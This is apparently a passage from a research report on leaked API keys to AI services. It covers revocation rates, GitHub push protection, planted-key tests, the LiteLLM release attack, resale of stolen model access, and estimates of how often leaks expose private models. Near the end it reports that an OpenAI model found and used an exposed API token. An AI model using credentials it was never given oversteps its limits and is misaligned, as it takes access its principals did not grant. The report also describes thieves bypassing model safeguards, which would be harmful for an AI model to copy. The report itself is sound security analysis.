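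These tests cover different keys, but they suggest that a leaked key either stops working fairly soon or lasts for years, probably because developers who notice the mistake act at once and those who haven't noticed after a year have little reason to look. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that it had found over the previous four years. The company's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% still worked. The median July bill was three cents among accounts whose spending the researchers could see, so most of those owners had no large bill to warn them and little reason to remember the key.

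The xAI keys differ from keys left over from abandoned experiments because an AI company uses its account every day. The company is more likely to notice a problem, but replacing a key is also more disruptive, because companies copy keys into build systems, packaged software and shared settings. GitGuardian points out that this leads many teams to do nothing. An average over all leaked keys is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI company's key will keep working.

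The retest helps assess Truffle Security's claim that leaks are rising. If 9% of working keys stop working each year, a steady leak rate would leave almost three times as many working keys per file from 2025 as from 2014. The actual ratio was 3.1, so most of the rise could be explained by older keys having had more time to be revoked. Files from 2025 had only 5% more working keys per file than those from 2023, while a steady leak rate would have produced about 20% more, so the true leak rate may have fallen slightly since 2023. This correction is crude because it applies GitGuardian's loss rate to a different set of keys, but a fall would fit with GitHub starting to block many leaks by default in 2024.

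### Blocking keys before publication

Push protection is the only main safeguard that can prevent a secret from being published. On 28 February 2023 GitHub made alerts about leaked secrets free for all public repositories, and in May 2023 it let those repositories switch on push protection. On 29 February 2024 it began blocking recognised secrets in public repositories by default.

Borisov reports that, in Truffle Security's data, the rate at which recognised types of secrets reached public code fell by about 53% in the 12 months around that last change. GitHub said in 2025 that the default block had stopped millions of secrets.

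The fall could have other causes. If the 53% counts only keys that still worked in 2026, as most of the study does, faster revocation may explain part of the fall, since GitHub also reports leaks to many of the companies whose keys it blocks. But owners had less time to revoke the keys that leaked after the change, which would make the fall look smaller than it was.

Comparing secrets that GitHub blocks with those it doesn't makes it more likely that the block itself reduced leaks. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) also describes fewer leaks of some keys, but no effect on leaks of MySQL and MongoDB database logins, which GitHub's filter misses. Faster revocation can't explain that difference, because GitGuardian counts leaked secrets whether or not they still work.

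Still, 199,843 of the working keys Truffle Security found were leaked after the block became the default. Some developers presumably overrode it, but GitHub would have let many of these keys through anyway. Its default list covers more than 200 types of key from over 180 companies. GitHub treats database logins and private cryptographic keys as generic, and blocks them only if an organisation turns that option on. Of the working keys, 51.8% belonged to types that GitHub doesn't block by default. The share may be lower among new leaks, because issuers revoke many of the recognised keys, so fewer of them appear in a sample of working keys.

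GitHub recognises Google API keys but deliberately does not block them. Google uses the same opening characters for Maps keys, which developers normally put in public web pages, and Gemini keys, which run up charges and need to stay secret, so a scanner can't tell them apart by format alone. Truffle Security found 33,343 working Google API keys. Borisov also reports 31,374 working Gemini keys, with a median leak date of February 2025, but does not explain whether the two counts overlap. If Google's engineers use keys of this format to reach private models, push protection would not stop them from publishing one.

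GitHub's block on xAI keys came too late for the March leak and perhaps for the July one. Other new AI companies face the same delay. For example, GitHub added a detector for keys from Lovable Labs, an AI coding company, in August 2026 (*Secret scanning coverage updates*, 2026). GitHub may never add a detector for keys that a company gives its staff in an unusual internal format.

### Telling the developer

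After a key is published, someone who can revoke it has to learn of the leak. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that ordinary alerts appear on the repository's security page. In a personal repository, the developer who leaked the key may be the only person who sees the alert. GitHub also checks whether some keys still work, so a security team can deal with a live DeepSeek key before an expired one, an example from *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March* (2026).

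GitGuardian's emails also go to the developer, but its report doesn't give the number that led to revocation. Truffle Security told users and partner companies about the working secrets it had found on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025, and when it checked six months later, 80.9% still worked. Of the developers, 63.7% had made no attempt to fix the leak. The study had no comparison group of developers who received no warning, so it can't show how much the warnings helped. Some of the secrets were many years old, so their owners may no longer have read the messages.

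A more useful comparison is GitGuardian's research with Google on private keys for websites. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations whose keys had leaked, and fewer than 10% replied, though an organisation may fix a leak without replying, as xAI did. The researchers then went to the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers rely on. These few issuers completed the revocations that hundreds of owners had not, and all the keys and certificates ended up revoked.

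Publicizing a leak doesn't guarantee that the credentials are revoked quickly either. In 2026 Krebs reported that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had leaked a collection of credentials. An administrator's GitHub token from the leak still worked two days later, according to Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*. Truffle Security also reconstructed the repository after CISA had taken it down.

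Both xAI keys also kept working after the person who had published them was warned, but xAI revoked the March key within a day of hearing about it directly.

### Revocation by the issuer

The company that issued a key can revoke it without waiting for the owner, but GitHub's partner programme doesn't require this. According to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026), for example, the email service Resend may either revoke a leaked key or notify the customer's administrators.

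The results differ enormously by type of key. Borisov gives these figures from Truffle Security's study:

| Type of secret | Found | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm token | 101,886 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Hugging Face token | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub token | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL login | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL login | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

GitHub and npm can automatically revoke their own tokens, whereas a database login usually has no central issuer. Truffle Security attributes much of the gap to this difference, and it is hard to think of another explanation for all of it. Some of the tokens may have expired or never worked, and issuers sometimes retire an old type, as Hugging Face did with its organisation tokens. The database shares also look high, given how many sample logins developers publish, though Truffle Security may have discarded some of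 those before counting.

Comparing one type of key across sites avoids some of these problems. Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket, which have no similar programme. Other differences between developers on the three sites may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

AWS usually restricts a leaked key instead of revoking it. AWS says this prevents some misuse without disrupting the customer's systems, and that it notifies the customer by email, in the account's dashboard and through a support case. Truffle Security found 929 restricted keys that still worked. At least 112 of them carried a version of the restrictions that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so they had been restricted for about three years or more. A restricted key is less dangerous than an ordinary one, but the owners of these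 keys had apparently ignored AWS's warnings.

A company that revokes most of its leaked keys can still miss some types. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked GitHub app keys that still worked, some with administrator access. GitHub apps are programs that act on repositories under their own identity.

Anyone who finds a leaked key can also start its revocation if the issuer allows it. Since March 2026, people have been able to submit five types of GitHub token that they find, and GitHub revokes them automatically (GitHub, 2026). Truffle Security built a tool that scans new code and submits any working GitHub token it finds. In a demonstration, the tool had a token revoked 12 seconds after the token was published. In autumn 2026, the company started a programme to work with issuers on revoking 1.4 million live secrets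 that it tracks, according to its blog, *The Dig*.

A service like this would probably have helped most in the March xAI case. If xAI had accepted automated reports of leaked keys, GitGuardian's system could have reported this one on the first day, without anyone having to notice the x.ai address.

### What the model companies do now

When Anthropic joined GitHub's programme in August 2024, GitHub (2024) said that Anthropic would revoke the tokens it received. Anthropic tells customers in *API Key Best Practices* that it automatically deactivates any Claude key GitHub finds in a public repository and emails the user. xAI now makes a similar promise.

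OpenAI, Google and Meta also take part in the programme, but their participation doesn't show what they do with the keys. Dylan Ayrey, Truffle Security's chief executive, said in a sponsored podcast interview, Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026), that OpenAI revokes exposed keys and that Google and AWS mostly do not. His company often deals with these issuers, but it also sells a product that companies need more if issuers don't revoke keys. His claim about Google is consistent with the many working Gemini keys in the study. Google's practice may be changing, since Truffle Security announced a collaboration with Google Cloud on exposed secrets in autumn 2026.

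Leaked Hugging Face tokens matter more for private models because they can open the model files themselves. Lasso found 1,681 working tokens in 2023 with simple searches of two sites, while Truffle Security found only 15 in its copy of 224 million GitHub repositories. The searches covered different places, but such a large difference suggests that Hugging Face tokens in the current version of public GitHub code now rarely keep working for long. Hugging Face's own datasets contained 787 working tokens, so the same does not hold for tokens leaked elsewhere.

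The same limit applies to the other companies. OpenAI keys were among the secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket that still worked six months after Truffle Security reported them. A company may revoke every key that GitHub reports and still not revoke keys leaked on other sites.

These promises are also for customers, and none of these companies explains on its pages how it treats its own engineers' keys. Automatic revocation should work on those keys too if they look like customers' keys, unless the company has exempted its own accounts to protect important systems.

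### Narrower keys and shorter lifetimes

A narrow scope limits what an outsider can do with a leaked key, though it doesn't make the key stop working sooner. This benefit follows from how servers check permissions, so it doesn't need much evidence. Whether people will choose narrow scopes is less certain.

Truffle Security's AWS data suggest that many leaked keys have no effective limits. Of 64,024 different leaked keys, one in six was a root key, which has full control of an account and can't be restricted. Of the 817 working keys that researchers linked to a business, 768 had full control of the account. That share is probably too high for business keys in general, because the researchers identified many of the owners from account details that only a key with broad permissions can read.

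Narrower permissions could have limited each leaked xAI key to the few models its owner needed, instead of dozens, but they would not have shortened either leak. Someone has to update such permissions whenever an engineer starts work on another model, which is probably why so many keys cover everything.

A short-lived credential stops working after a set period, even if nobody notices the leak or reports it to the issuer. GitGuardian recommends that companies replace permanent keys with short-lived credentials, issued to each program after it proves its identity. In GitGuardian's customer data, 60.4% of the problems its software flagged were secrets overdue for replacement.

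GitGuardian, which sells software for managing credentials, gives no figures on whether companies that switched to short-lived tokens suffered less misuse. Truffle Security's study can't measure the effect either, because it looked at keys that still worked almost a year after the crawl, and a token that lasts an hour would have expired long before then. The argument for short lifetimes is still strong, because the server rejects an expired token no matter who holds it.

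The program still needs a way to get new tokens. If it uses a permanent key for this and the developer publishes that key, the outsider can get new tokens too. Protection is better if the engineer has to log in with a second proof of identity, or if an automated job can prove which machine it is running on. Setting up such systems takes more work than pasting a key into a settings file.

If both xAI keys had been tokens that expired after an hour, the March leak would have lasted an hour instead of about two months, and the July key would have stopped working before Krebs could report that it still worked. An hour may still be too long if someone is watching for new keys.

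## Planted keys and real attacks: how quickly leaked keys are used

Researchers measure how fast strangers use leaked keys by publishing working ones and logging every use. When they plant a key on GitHub, someone often tries it within minutes. Almost all of these tests used AWS keys, so the results may not apply to keys for private models. In the best-documented real attack, on the software company LiteLLM in 2026, the first known use of the leaked key came more than four months after the leak.

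### Tests with planted keys

Tests that deliberately leak AWS keys were so common by 2024 that ramimac (2024), in *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, called them a genre and listed examples going back to 2020. The results on GitHub are fairly consistent. In an older test, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, the first intruder took one minute to use the leaked credentials. In 2025 the security company Entro planted AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and Pastebin, a site for sharing text. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest.

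Intruders take longer to use keys leaked on less closely watched sites. In 2024 another security company, Clutch Security, spread AWS keys across about a dozen sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports how soon intruders used the keys, but not how many keys there were. Intruders used those on GitHub and Docker Hub, a store of packaged software, within a few minutes. They took several hours on Pastebin and on PyPI, where developers share Python code, and one to five days on GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and four other places. Nobody used the keys on npm or in private gists.

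Clutch also replaced some keys every hour and leaked each replacement, and intruders used the new keys just as often. Any working key will attract intruders if someone publishes it, and the result doesn't mean that the old keys kept working. The result matters mainly where the leak continues, for instance if a program prints its current key in a public log. *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, the company's announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, therefore goes too far in treating the result as a failure of rotation.

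The most informative test is a small one from 2026 by Codatus, a start-up that plans to sell alerts about changes to repositories. Codatus put 75 AWS keys in 75 private repositories, then made each repository public for a set time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours. *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (Codatus, 2026) reports that the first use came after six minutes and that most first visits came at around eight. Nobody used any of the 15 keys that were public for only a minute. Making a repository private again gave limited protection, since 38 of the 139 recorded uses came afterwards.

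Many of the other keys also went unused. Codatus traced the 139 uses to three parties, which reached 32, eight and two repositories, so strangers used at most 42 of the 75 keys, and fewer if two parties reached the same repository. Outside the one-minute group, at least 18 of the 60 keys went unused. "Within minutes" therefore applies only to the keys that someone used, and a good share of keys may escape notice, at least for the first few hours.

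Thieves start using stolen keys quickly. In May 2026 CyberDesserts, a security blog, set up a decoy AI server with AWS keys in its settings files. Its *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes six cases in which someone used a key about 30 to 105 seconds after an intruder first read it, and a seventh that took 37 minutes. These times start when the intruder read the file, so they can't be compared with the GitHub times, which start at publication. Some of the machines that used the keys had never visited the server, so the first thief must have passed the keys on. Someone was still using at least one key 17 hours after the server shut down.

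### What the visitors did

Using a leaked key isn't always an attack. In a test described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors internet threats, strangers tried AWS keys within minutes of their being posted on GitHub, but almost all the attempts came from one company. Security companies and researchers, including Truffle Security, also test leaked keys.

In the Codatus test, 126 of the 139 uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys still worked, repeatedly for a day. Codatus calls this operation a harvester, which seems right, because someone who wanted to warn the owner would not need to keep checking. Another eight came from a machine running Truffle Security's scanner. The last five came from a visitor who started to list what was in the account.

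The intruders who used Entro's keys were more interested in AI. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes one who first looked up how much the account was spending, probably to judge what the account was worth. Another made nine requests to find out which AI models the account could use. Intruders then tried hundreds of times to run models, and failed only because Entro had restricted the keys. Most of the requests came from scripts, but some appeared to come from a web browser, which suggests that people were looking more closely at keys the scripts had found.

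AWS reacted slowly to the planted keys. GitHub reported each of Codatus's keys to AWS, which restricted them between 4.5 and 9 hours after publication. Until then the keys kept all their permissions, so the first visitors had several hours to use them. Clutch similarly found that intruders often acted before AWS warned the customer.

### Whether keys to private models attract visitors as fast

AWS keys suit this kind of test because the account owner can log every request and limit a planted key so that it does little harm. Only an AI company could run the same test with a key to its private models, perhaps by planting one that leads to a decoy account. No company appears to have published such a test.

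Part of the AWS result should also apply to AI keys, because thieves can watch new public commits on GitHub for any kind of key. GitGuardian's scanner found xAI's March key on the day of the commit, and a thief with similar software could have found it just as soon. If a popular type of AI key appears in a public GitHub repository today, thieves seem likely to start using it within a day, and quite possibly within minutes.

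The result applies less well to keys with an unfamiliar format. AWS keys have started with the same recognisable characters for years, so thieves have had time to build tools that search for them. In the spring of 2025, GitHub was only starting to recognise xAI keys, and many thieves were probably no further ahead. Their programs may never detect a key in a company's own internal format.

A thief with a working key may also not realise what it opens. Programs that test stolen keys seem to request well-known models by name, so they would miss an unreleased one. One request to xAI's server would reveal that model's name, but a thief who only wants to resell a popular model has little reason to send it.

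### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM makes a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to many AI companies' models. On 27 May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file that contained an administrator's key, or "master key", to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake and, about three hours later, deleted the file with a second commit and noted that the key needed revoking. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, admit that nobody revoked it. The first commit stayed in the public history until 22 October, like the one in which Ruth published her key.

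On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to take over the tool. LiteLLM's agents used the tool to propose changes to code on GitHub, so it held a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given it a token that belonged to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, although one limited to a few repositories would have been enough. The owner's token had unlimited scope and did not require a second proof of identity. With it, the attacker stole the tokens of two engineers and then searched LiteLLM's other systems, mainly for keys to AI companies' models.

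Eleven days later the attacker changed LiteLLM's release process to build the software from an altered copy. An account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office normally has to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The relaxed rule probably made little difference, because the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule.

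The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for 21 October:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker changes the release process |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The malicious version, 1.107.0, appears on PyPI |
| 12:06 | A researcher at another company, Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
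| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the altered versions from Docker Hub |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying stolen AWS credentials on AI models |

In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) puts the last time within about four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker wanted to know which of Amazon's AI models each stolen account could use.

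The release contained malware that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the user never opened LiteLLM.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. But one infected computer may hold keys to many services. When Martin's report appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

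It isn't known when the attacker found the key. They may have found it in the repository's history in October, or saved it in May and waited. If a harvester had collected it in May, it might not have easily identified the key's purpose, because the key opened one company's internal tool and not a popular service. The 136-day delay therefore doesn't contradict the delays of minutes that researchers measured for AWS keys. It also shows that a leaked key isn't necessarily safe because nobody used it in the first week.

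Revoking the key in May would have prevented this attack. LiteLLM was generally aware of security risks, since it had already tightened its defences after a similar attack in March. In November, LiteLLM (2026) also stopped using a stored key to sign its releases, so attackers have one fewer secret to steal.

The LiteLLM case is weaker evidence about private models, because LiteLLM connects its customers to other companies' models and the leaked key did not give access to an unreleased one. The harm to outsiders came through LiteLLM's software. An engineer at an AI company who installed the malicious version could have had a key to a private model stolen without publishing the key, but nobody has reported this.

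### Stolen model access for sale

The attacker's interest in Amazon's AI models fits a wider trade. Sysdig, a security company, coined the word "LLMjacking" for using someone else's cloud-hosted AI models through stolen credentials or exposed services while the victim pays the bill. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which thieves use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Thieves collected leaked keys for cryptojacking well before AI models became valuable, and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found one group watching GitHub for AWS keys.

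Some thieves use the stolen access themselves. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) covered research by the security company Permiso into AI chatbots that ran on stolen cloud access. Cabra describes Storm-2139, a group that stole API keys from Microsoft's customers, bypassed the models' safeguards and produced deepfakes and other harmful images for profit.

Other thieves resell the access. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes this trade. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, and others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine many stolen accounts and sell access to them. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, and that one victim received almost $1 million in charges. In another case, thieves made more than 500,000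 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Some victims had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used.

Google's investigators also saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). Companies call in investigators when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are much worse than average. The three-cent median bill that Truffle Security found suggests that, at any given moment, most owners of a leaked key are not paying for a criminal's use of it.

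*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), from Google-owned Wiz, is the most detailed account of how thieves use a stolen key. In October 2026, at least nine companies that provide tools or hosting for AI developers disclosed break-ins, and three more had done so by 3 November. In many of these attacks, the thieves were looking for customers' AI keys. The report follows two keys that thieves had probably taken from one of the hacked companies. The thieves tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Their program first requested Claude Fable 5.1. When that failed, it requested Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and got an answer.

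For the next few days, the thieves sent only 14 to 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, they tried one of the keys on models from many companies, then made about 800,000 requests with it in thirty hours. About 90% of the requests succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models.

These keys came from a break-in, not from public code, so the 30 minutes doesn't measure how fast thieves find a leaked key, but the case does suggest how they use a key once they have it. An AI company that looked only for sudden heavy use would have missed the first four days, and a few dozen requests a day would be hard to tell from an engineer's normal work. The thieves also asked for a very strong model first, so they would probably be interested in a key to an unreleased model that outperformed the public ones, if they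 knew what it was.

Volume matters for distillation, and at the rate Wiz observed, a thief could collect five million answers in about nine days. Two of the companies that disclosed break-ins, OpenCode and CommandCode, think the attackers wanted access for distillation.

Resellers may have less use for private models, because their customers want cheap access to models they already know and wouldn't recognize a name like "research-grok-2p5v-1018". A reseller with one of xAI's leaked keys might have sold access to the public Grok models and ignored the private ones.

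Thieves also have ways to get access to AI models without leaked keys. From December 2025 to January 2026, decoys set up by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against AI services that appeared to be open to the internet, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The attacks were part of a campaign with separate stages for finding services, testing them and selling access. Google lists public GitHub repositories as one of several sources of stolen credentials but does not say what share comes from them.

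### AI systems that look for keys

Attackers now use AI agents for some of this work. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign, recorded by Amazon's decoy servers, in which agents attacked AI applications to steal their API keys. Three of the companies hacked in October also reported signs of a "swarm" of agents.

AI can also speed up what follows a leak. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an attack investigated by Sysdig. An intruder with exposed AWS credentials gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and then used the victim's AI models. The intruder's code referred to accounts and repositories that did not exist, a typical mistake in AI-written code. Many of the scripts in the planted-key tests were just as fast and showed no sign of AI, so AI may help attackers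 more with working out what to do with keys than with finding them.

Keys to private models have unusual formats and unfamiliar names, which give them some protection from simple programs that look for leaked keys. AI agents could weaken this protection because they can read the surrounding code and may understand what a key is for. The agent need not belong to a criminal. Kenst (2026), in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, writes that OpenAI reported in autumn 2026 that one of its own models had found and used an API token exposed in a public GitHub repository.

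## Estimating how often a leak opens a private model

Strangers can find a leaked key within minutes, but most leaked keys have nothing to do with private models, and nobody has published a count of those that do. Estimating that count by starting from all leaked secrets and narrowing them down gives a very wide range. Counting the known cases gives only a minimum, but it rules out the lowest estimates.

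### From all leaked secrets to private models

A leaked secret opens a private model if it is for an AI service, is live, belongs to someone on an AI developer's staff, and has a scope that includes private models. The number of such leaks in a year is therefore

N × A × L × S × P

where N is the number of leaked secrets and A is the share that are for AI services. L is the share of those AI secrets that are live, S is the share of the live ones that belong to AI developers' staff, and P is the share of the staff keys that open private models. Only A and L have data behind them.

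| Condition | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| For an AI service (A) | 4.5% | Data for public GitHub in 2025 |
| Live (L) | 9% to 17% | Data, but from small groups of keys |
| Belongs to an AI developer's staff (S) | 0.001% to 0.1% | Guess |
| Scope includes private models (P) | 10% to 50% | Guess, with a few examples |

GitGuardian found 28.65 million secrets leaked in 2025, of which 4.5% were AI keys. The share that was live was 8.8% for secrets in MCP configuration files and 17% for OpenAI keys on websites. If those shares held for all AI keys, about 110,000 to 220,000 of those leaked in 2025 were live.

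The share of leaked AI keys that come from AI developers' own staff is much harder to estimate. GitHub had nearly 22.8 million active developers in 2025. If 20,000 of them (a guess) worked for AI developers and leaked AI keys as often as everyone else, about one leaked key in 1,100 would be theirs. The true share could easily be a hundred times lower, because these engineers work mostly in internal code. It could also be higher, because they use AI keys every day. Counting only staff is also slightly too strict, since a government employee leaked xAI's July key.

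Broad scopes are common, partly because they are often the default. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* explains that new Google Cloud keys are unrestricted, so they work for every service switched on in the project, including Gemini. But an engineer who leaks a key may work on a team that has no private models. GitGuardian uses risk models to rate working secrets, and it rates about 10% as low-impact. That figure helps little here, because a key can do plenty of damage without opening a private model.

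The calculation gives about 110 leaks a year that open a private model if every figure is at its highest, and about one every nine years if every figure is at its lowest. Almost all of that thousandfold difference comes from the two guesses. The calculation leaves out some routes to a private model, such as a cloud storage key that opens a folder of model files.

### The known cases

Public reports confirm three accidental leaks that opened an AI developer's private models. In 2023, a leaked token let Lasso download a private Microsoft model. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee's leaked key opened at least 60 fine-tuned and private models in 2025. Wiz described a leaked token that opened about 1,000 private models at an unnamed AI company. A second xAI key is only a probable fourth case, because Krebs did not report how many of the models it opened were private.

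Lasso's search may have found many more tokens that open private models, since its tokens together opened more than 10,000 of them, but the number of such tokens can't be worked out from the published totals.

Incident databases add little to this estimate. The Wiz database's entry for the March xAI leak relies on a single KrebsOnSecurity story, so a leak that no journalist covered would probably be missing from the database. The entry also describes all 60 models as "private and unreleased", while KrebsOnSecurity reported that only several were unreleased.

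No 2026 report appears to describe a leak that meets every condition, but one comes very close. On 21 November, Together AI, which runs open models, told its customers that prompts they had sent in June and July had leaked (*Security event*, 2026). *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents had committed a credential to a public GitHub repository. The company's scanner detected the credential, but an outsider had time to download the contents of a private Hugging Face repository with it. The outsider then searched the prompts for more credentials and tested the ones they found.

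The repository held prompts, not models, so the case does not count as a leak that opened a private model. If the repository had held model weights, the outsider could have downloaded them just as easily. The case is also one of the few in which an outsider is known to have used a credential that an AI company leaked by accident.

Fireworks AI, another company that runs models for customers, may have had a more serious leak. On 6 October 2026 it found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company at first had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models. On 9 November the company said that the intruder had reached incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts.

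Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group, but such groups use both leaked and stolen keys. The breach would be a fourth confirmed case if the credentials came from public code, but it doesn't belong in the count until someone shows that they did.

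### Why the real number is higher

A leak becomes a known case only if someone finds the key, checks what it opens and publishes the result. In large searches, researchers usually check only that a key works. Ayrey reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, and Zimmermann found 26,400 working keys on Gitee. Neither says how many opened private models.

Companies have little reason to disclose these leaks. The company with the 1,000 private models did not let Wiz name it. Neither California nor the EU clearly requires a company to report that a stranger queried a private model.

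Some companies may not know about their own leaks. In 2026 the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted links and credentials, then watched for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing prompts from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew until the researchers told them. These were break-ins rather than accidental leaks, but a stranger using an employee's key might be even harder to notice.

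### What Wiz's search implies

Wiz did not publish the number of companies behind its 65% figure. A reasonable assumption is 46 companies, with leaks at 30 of them (65.2%). Between 40 and 50, only totals of 40, 43, 46, 48 and 49 can give a share that rounds to 65%.

If the 46 companies were a random sample of a larger group, the share of that group with a leak would probably differ somewhat from 65%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for shares, gives a 95% range of about 51% to 77%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true share in about 95% of random samples.

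Wiz reported confirmed access to private models at only one company, or 2% of the 46. For such a small count, it is better to calculate the range directly from the probabilities. If a share p of all companies had such a leak, the chance of finding at most one among 46 would be

(1 − p)^46 + 46p(1 − p)^45

The range for p is about 0.1% to 12%. The top is the value at which the chance of finding at most one case among the 46 companies falls to 2.5%. The bottom, a little under 0.1%, is where the chance of finding at least one, 1 − (1 − p)^46, falls to 2.5%. Assuming 40 or 49 companies instead of 46 moves either end of the range by less than two percentage points.

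The number of companies whose leaks opened private models affects the estimate much more. One is a minimum, because Wiz described only a few examples of what it found. If the true number were five, the range would be about 4% to 24%.

Neither range fits this list well, because the companies were not a random sample. *Forbes* chose them for their prominence, and Wiz scanned nearly all of them, so the rate for the list itself has almost no sampling error. Its uncertainty comes from leaks that the scan missed and secrets that had nothing to do with the employer. For AI companies in general, the ranges are too narrow, because the list leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as thousands of obscure start-ups, and their rates could be quite different.

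The two shares are also not yearly rates, because the scan counted old secrets that still worked. Suppose every company leaks r secrets a year at random times, and each secret works for T years on average. The chance that a company has at least one working leaked secret on a given day is then 1 − e^(−rT). This equals 65% when rT is about 1.05, which could mean one leak every two years with each secret lasting two years, or 13 leaks a year with each lasting a month.

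Starting from 2%, the same calculation for private models gives one leak per company about every 90 years if keys last two years, or about every four years if they last a month. The scan can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Why the GitHub average doesn't carry over

The average for all of GitHub might give a quick estimate of a yearly rate. According to GitGuardian, 1.5% of public commits in 2025 contained a secret. At that rate, a company with 1,000 staff who each made 50 public commits a year would leak 1,000 × 50 × 0.015 = 750 secrets a year. Fifty commits is below the average of about 85 per developer (1.94 billion commits by 22.8 million developers).

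The average covers everyone who publishes code on GitHub, including students and hobbyists, so it may not fit an AI company. The company's staff may publish very little, and the company may scan what they do publish. The estimate also changes if we count repositories instead of commits. If each of the 1,000 employees had one active public repository, the GitHub-wide share of 5.6% would mean 56 repositories with at least one secret.

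Data on actual companies also suggest that 750 is too high. The 13 consulting firms that GitGuardian studied averaged 141 leaked secrets each, and large consulting firms employ far more than 1,000 people. The comparison is rough because that average excludes less serious leaks. The average is also a poor guide to a particular company, even within one industry, because five of the firms accounted for 72% of the total, or about 264 each, while the other eight averaged about 64.

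The largest company without a leak in Wiz's search had 28 members on GitHub. If each made 50 commits a year and leaked secrets at the average rate, they would publish 21 secrets a year. About two of those would work if the 8.8% rate from MCP files applied. Wiz searched years of history and found none. Because this company was picked for having no leak, it can't show that the average is wrong for the others, but it shows how far one company can be from the average.

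Changing the assumptions moves the answer enormously. These three calculations are all for a company with 1,000 staff:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commits per employee per year | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 1.5 | 15 | 32 |
| Leaked secrets per year | 7.5 | 750 | 6,400 |
| Share for AI services | 4.5% | 4.5% | 25% |
| Share of those that work | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17% |
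| Share of those that open the employer's private models | 2% | 25% | 50% |
| Leaks that open a private model, per year | 0.0006 | 0.7 | 136 |

The high leak rate is GitGuardian's figure for commits written with Claude Code, and the low rate is a tenth of the average, an assumed figure for a careful company. The number of commits and the share of leaks that open private models are guesses in all three columns. The high result is more than 200,000 times the low one.

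The low and high rates are both implausible. At the low rate, 46 companies of this size would together produce one such leak about every 37 years, but there have been at least three since late 2023. At the high rate, even a company with 28 employees would leak about four such keys a year, which is hard to reconcile with a search that found no working secrets at about a third of the companies. The middle result of 0.7 is not a best estimate, because it depends on guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of ten.

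### The range that survives
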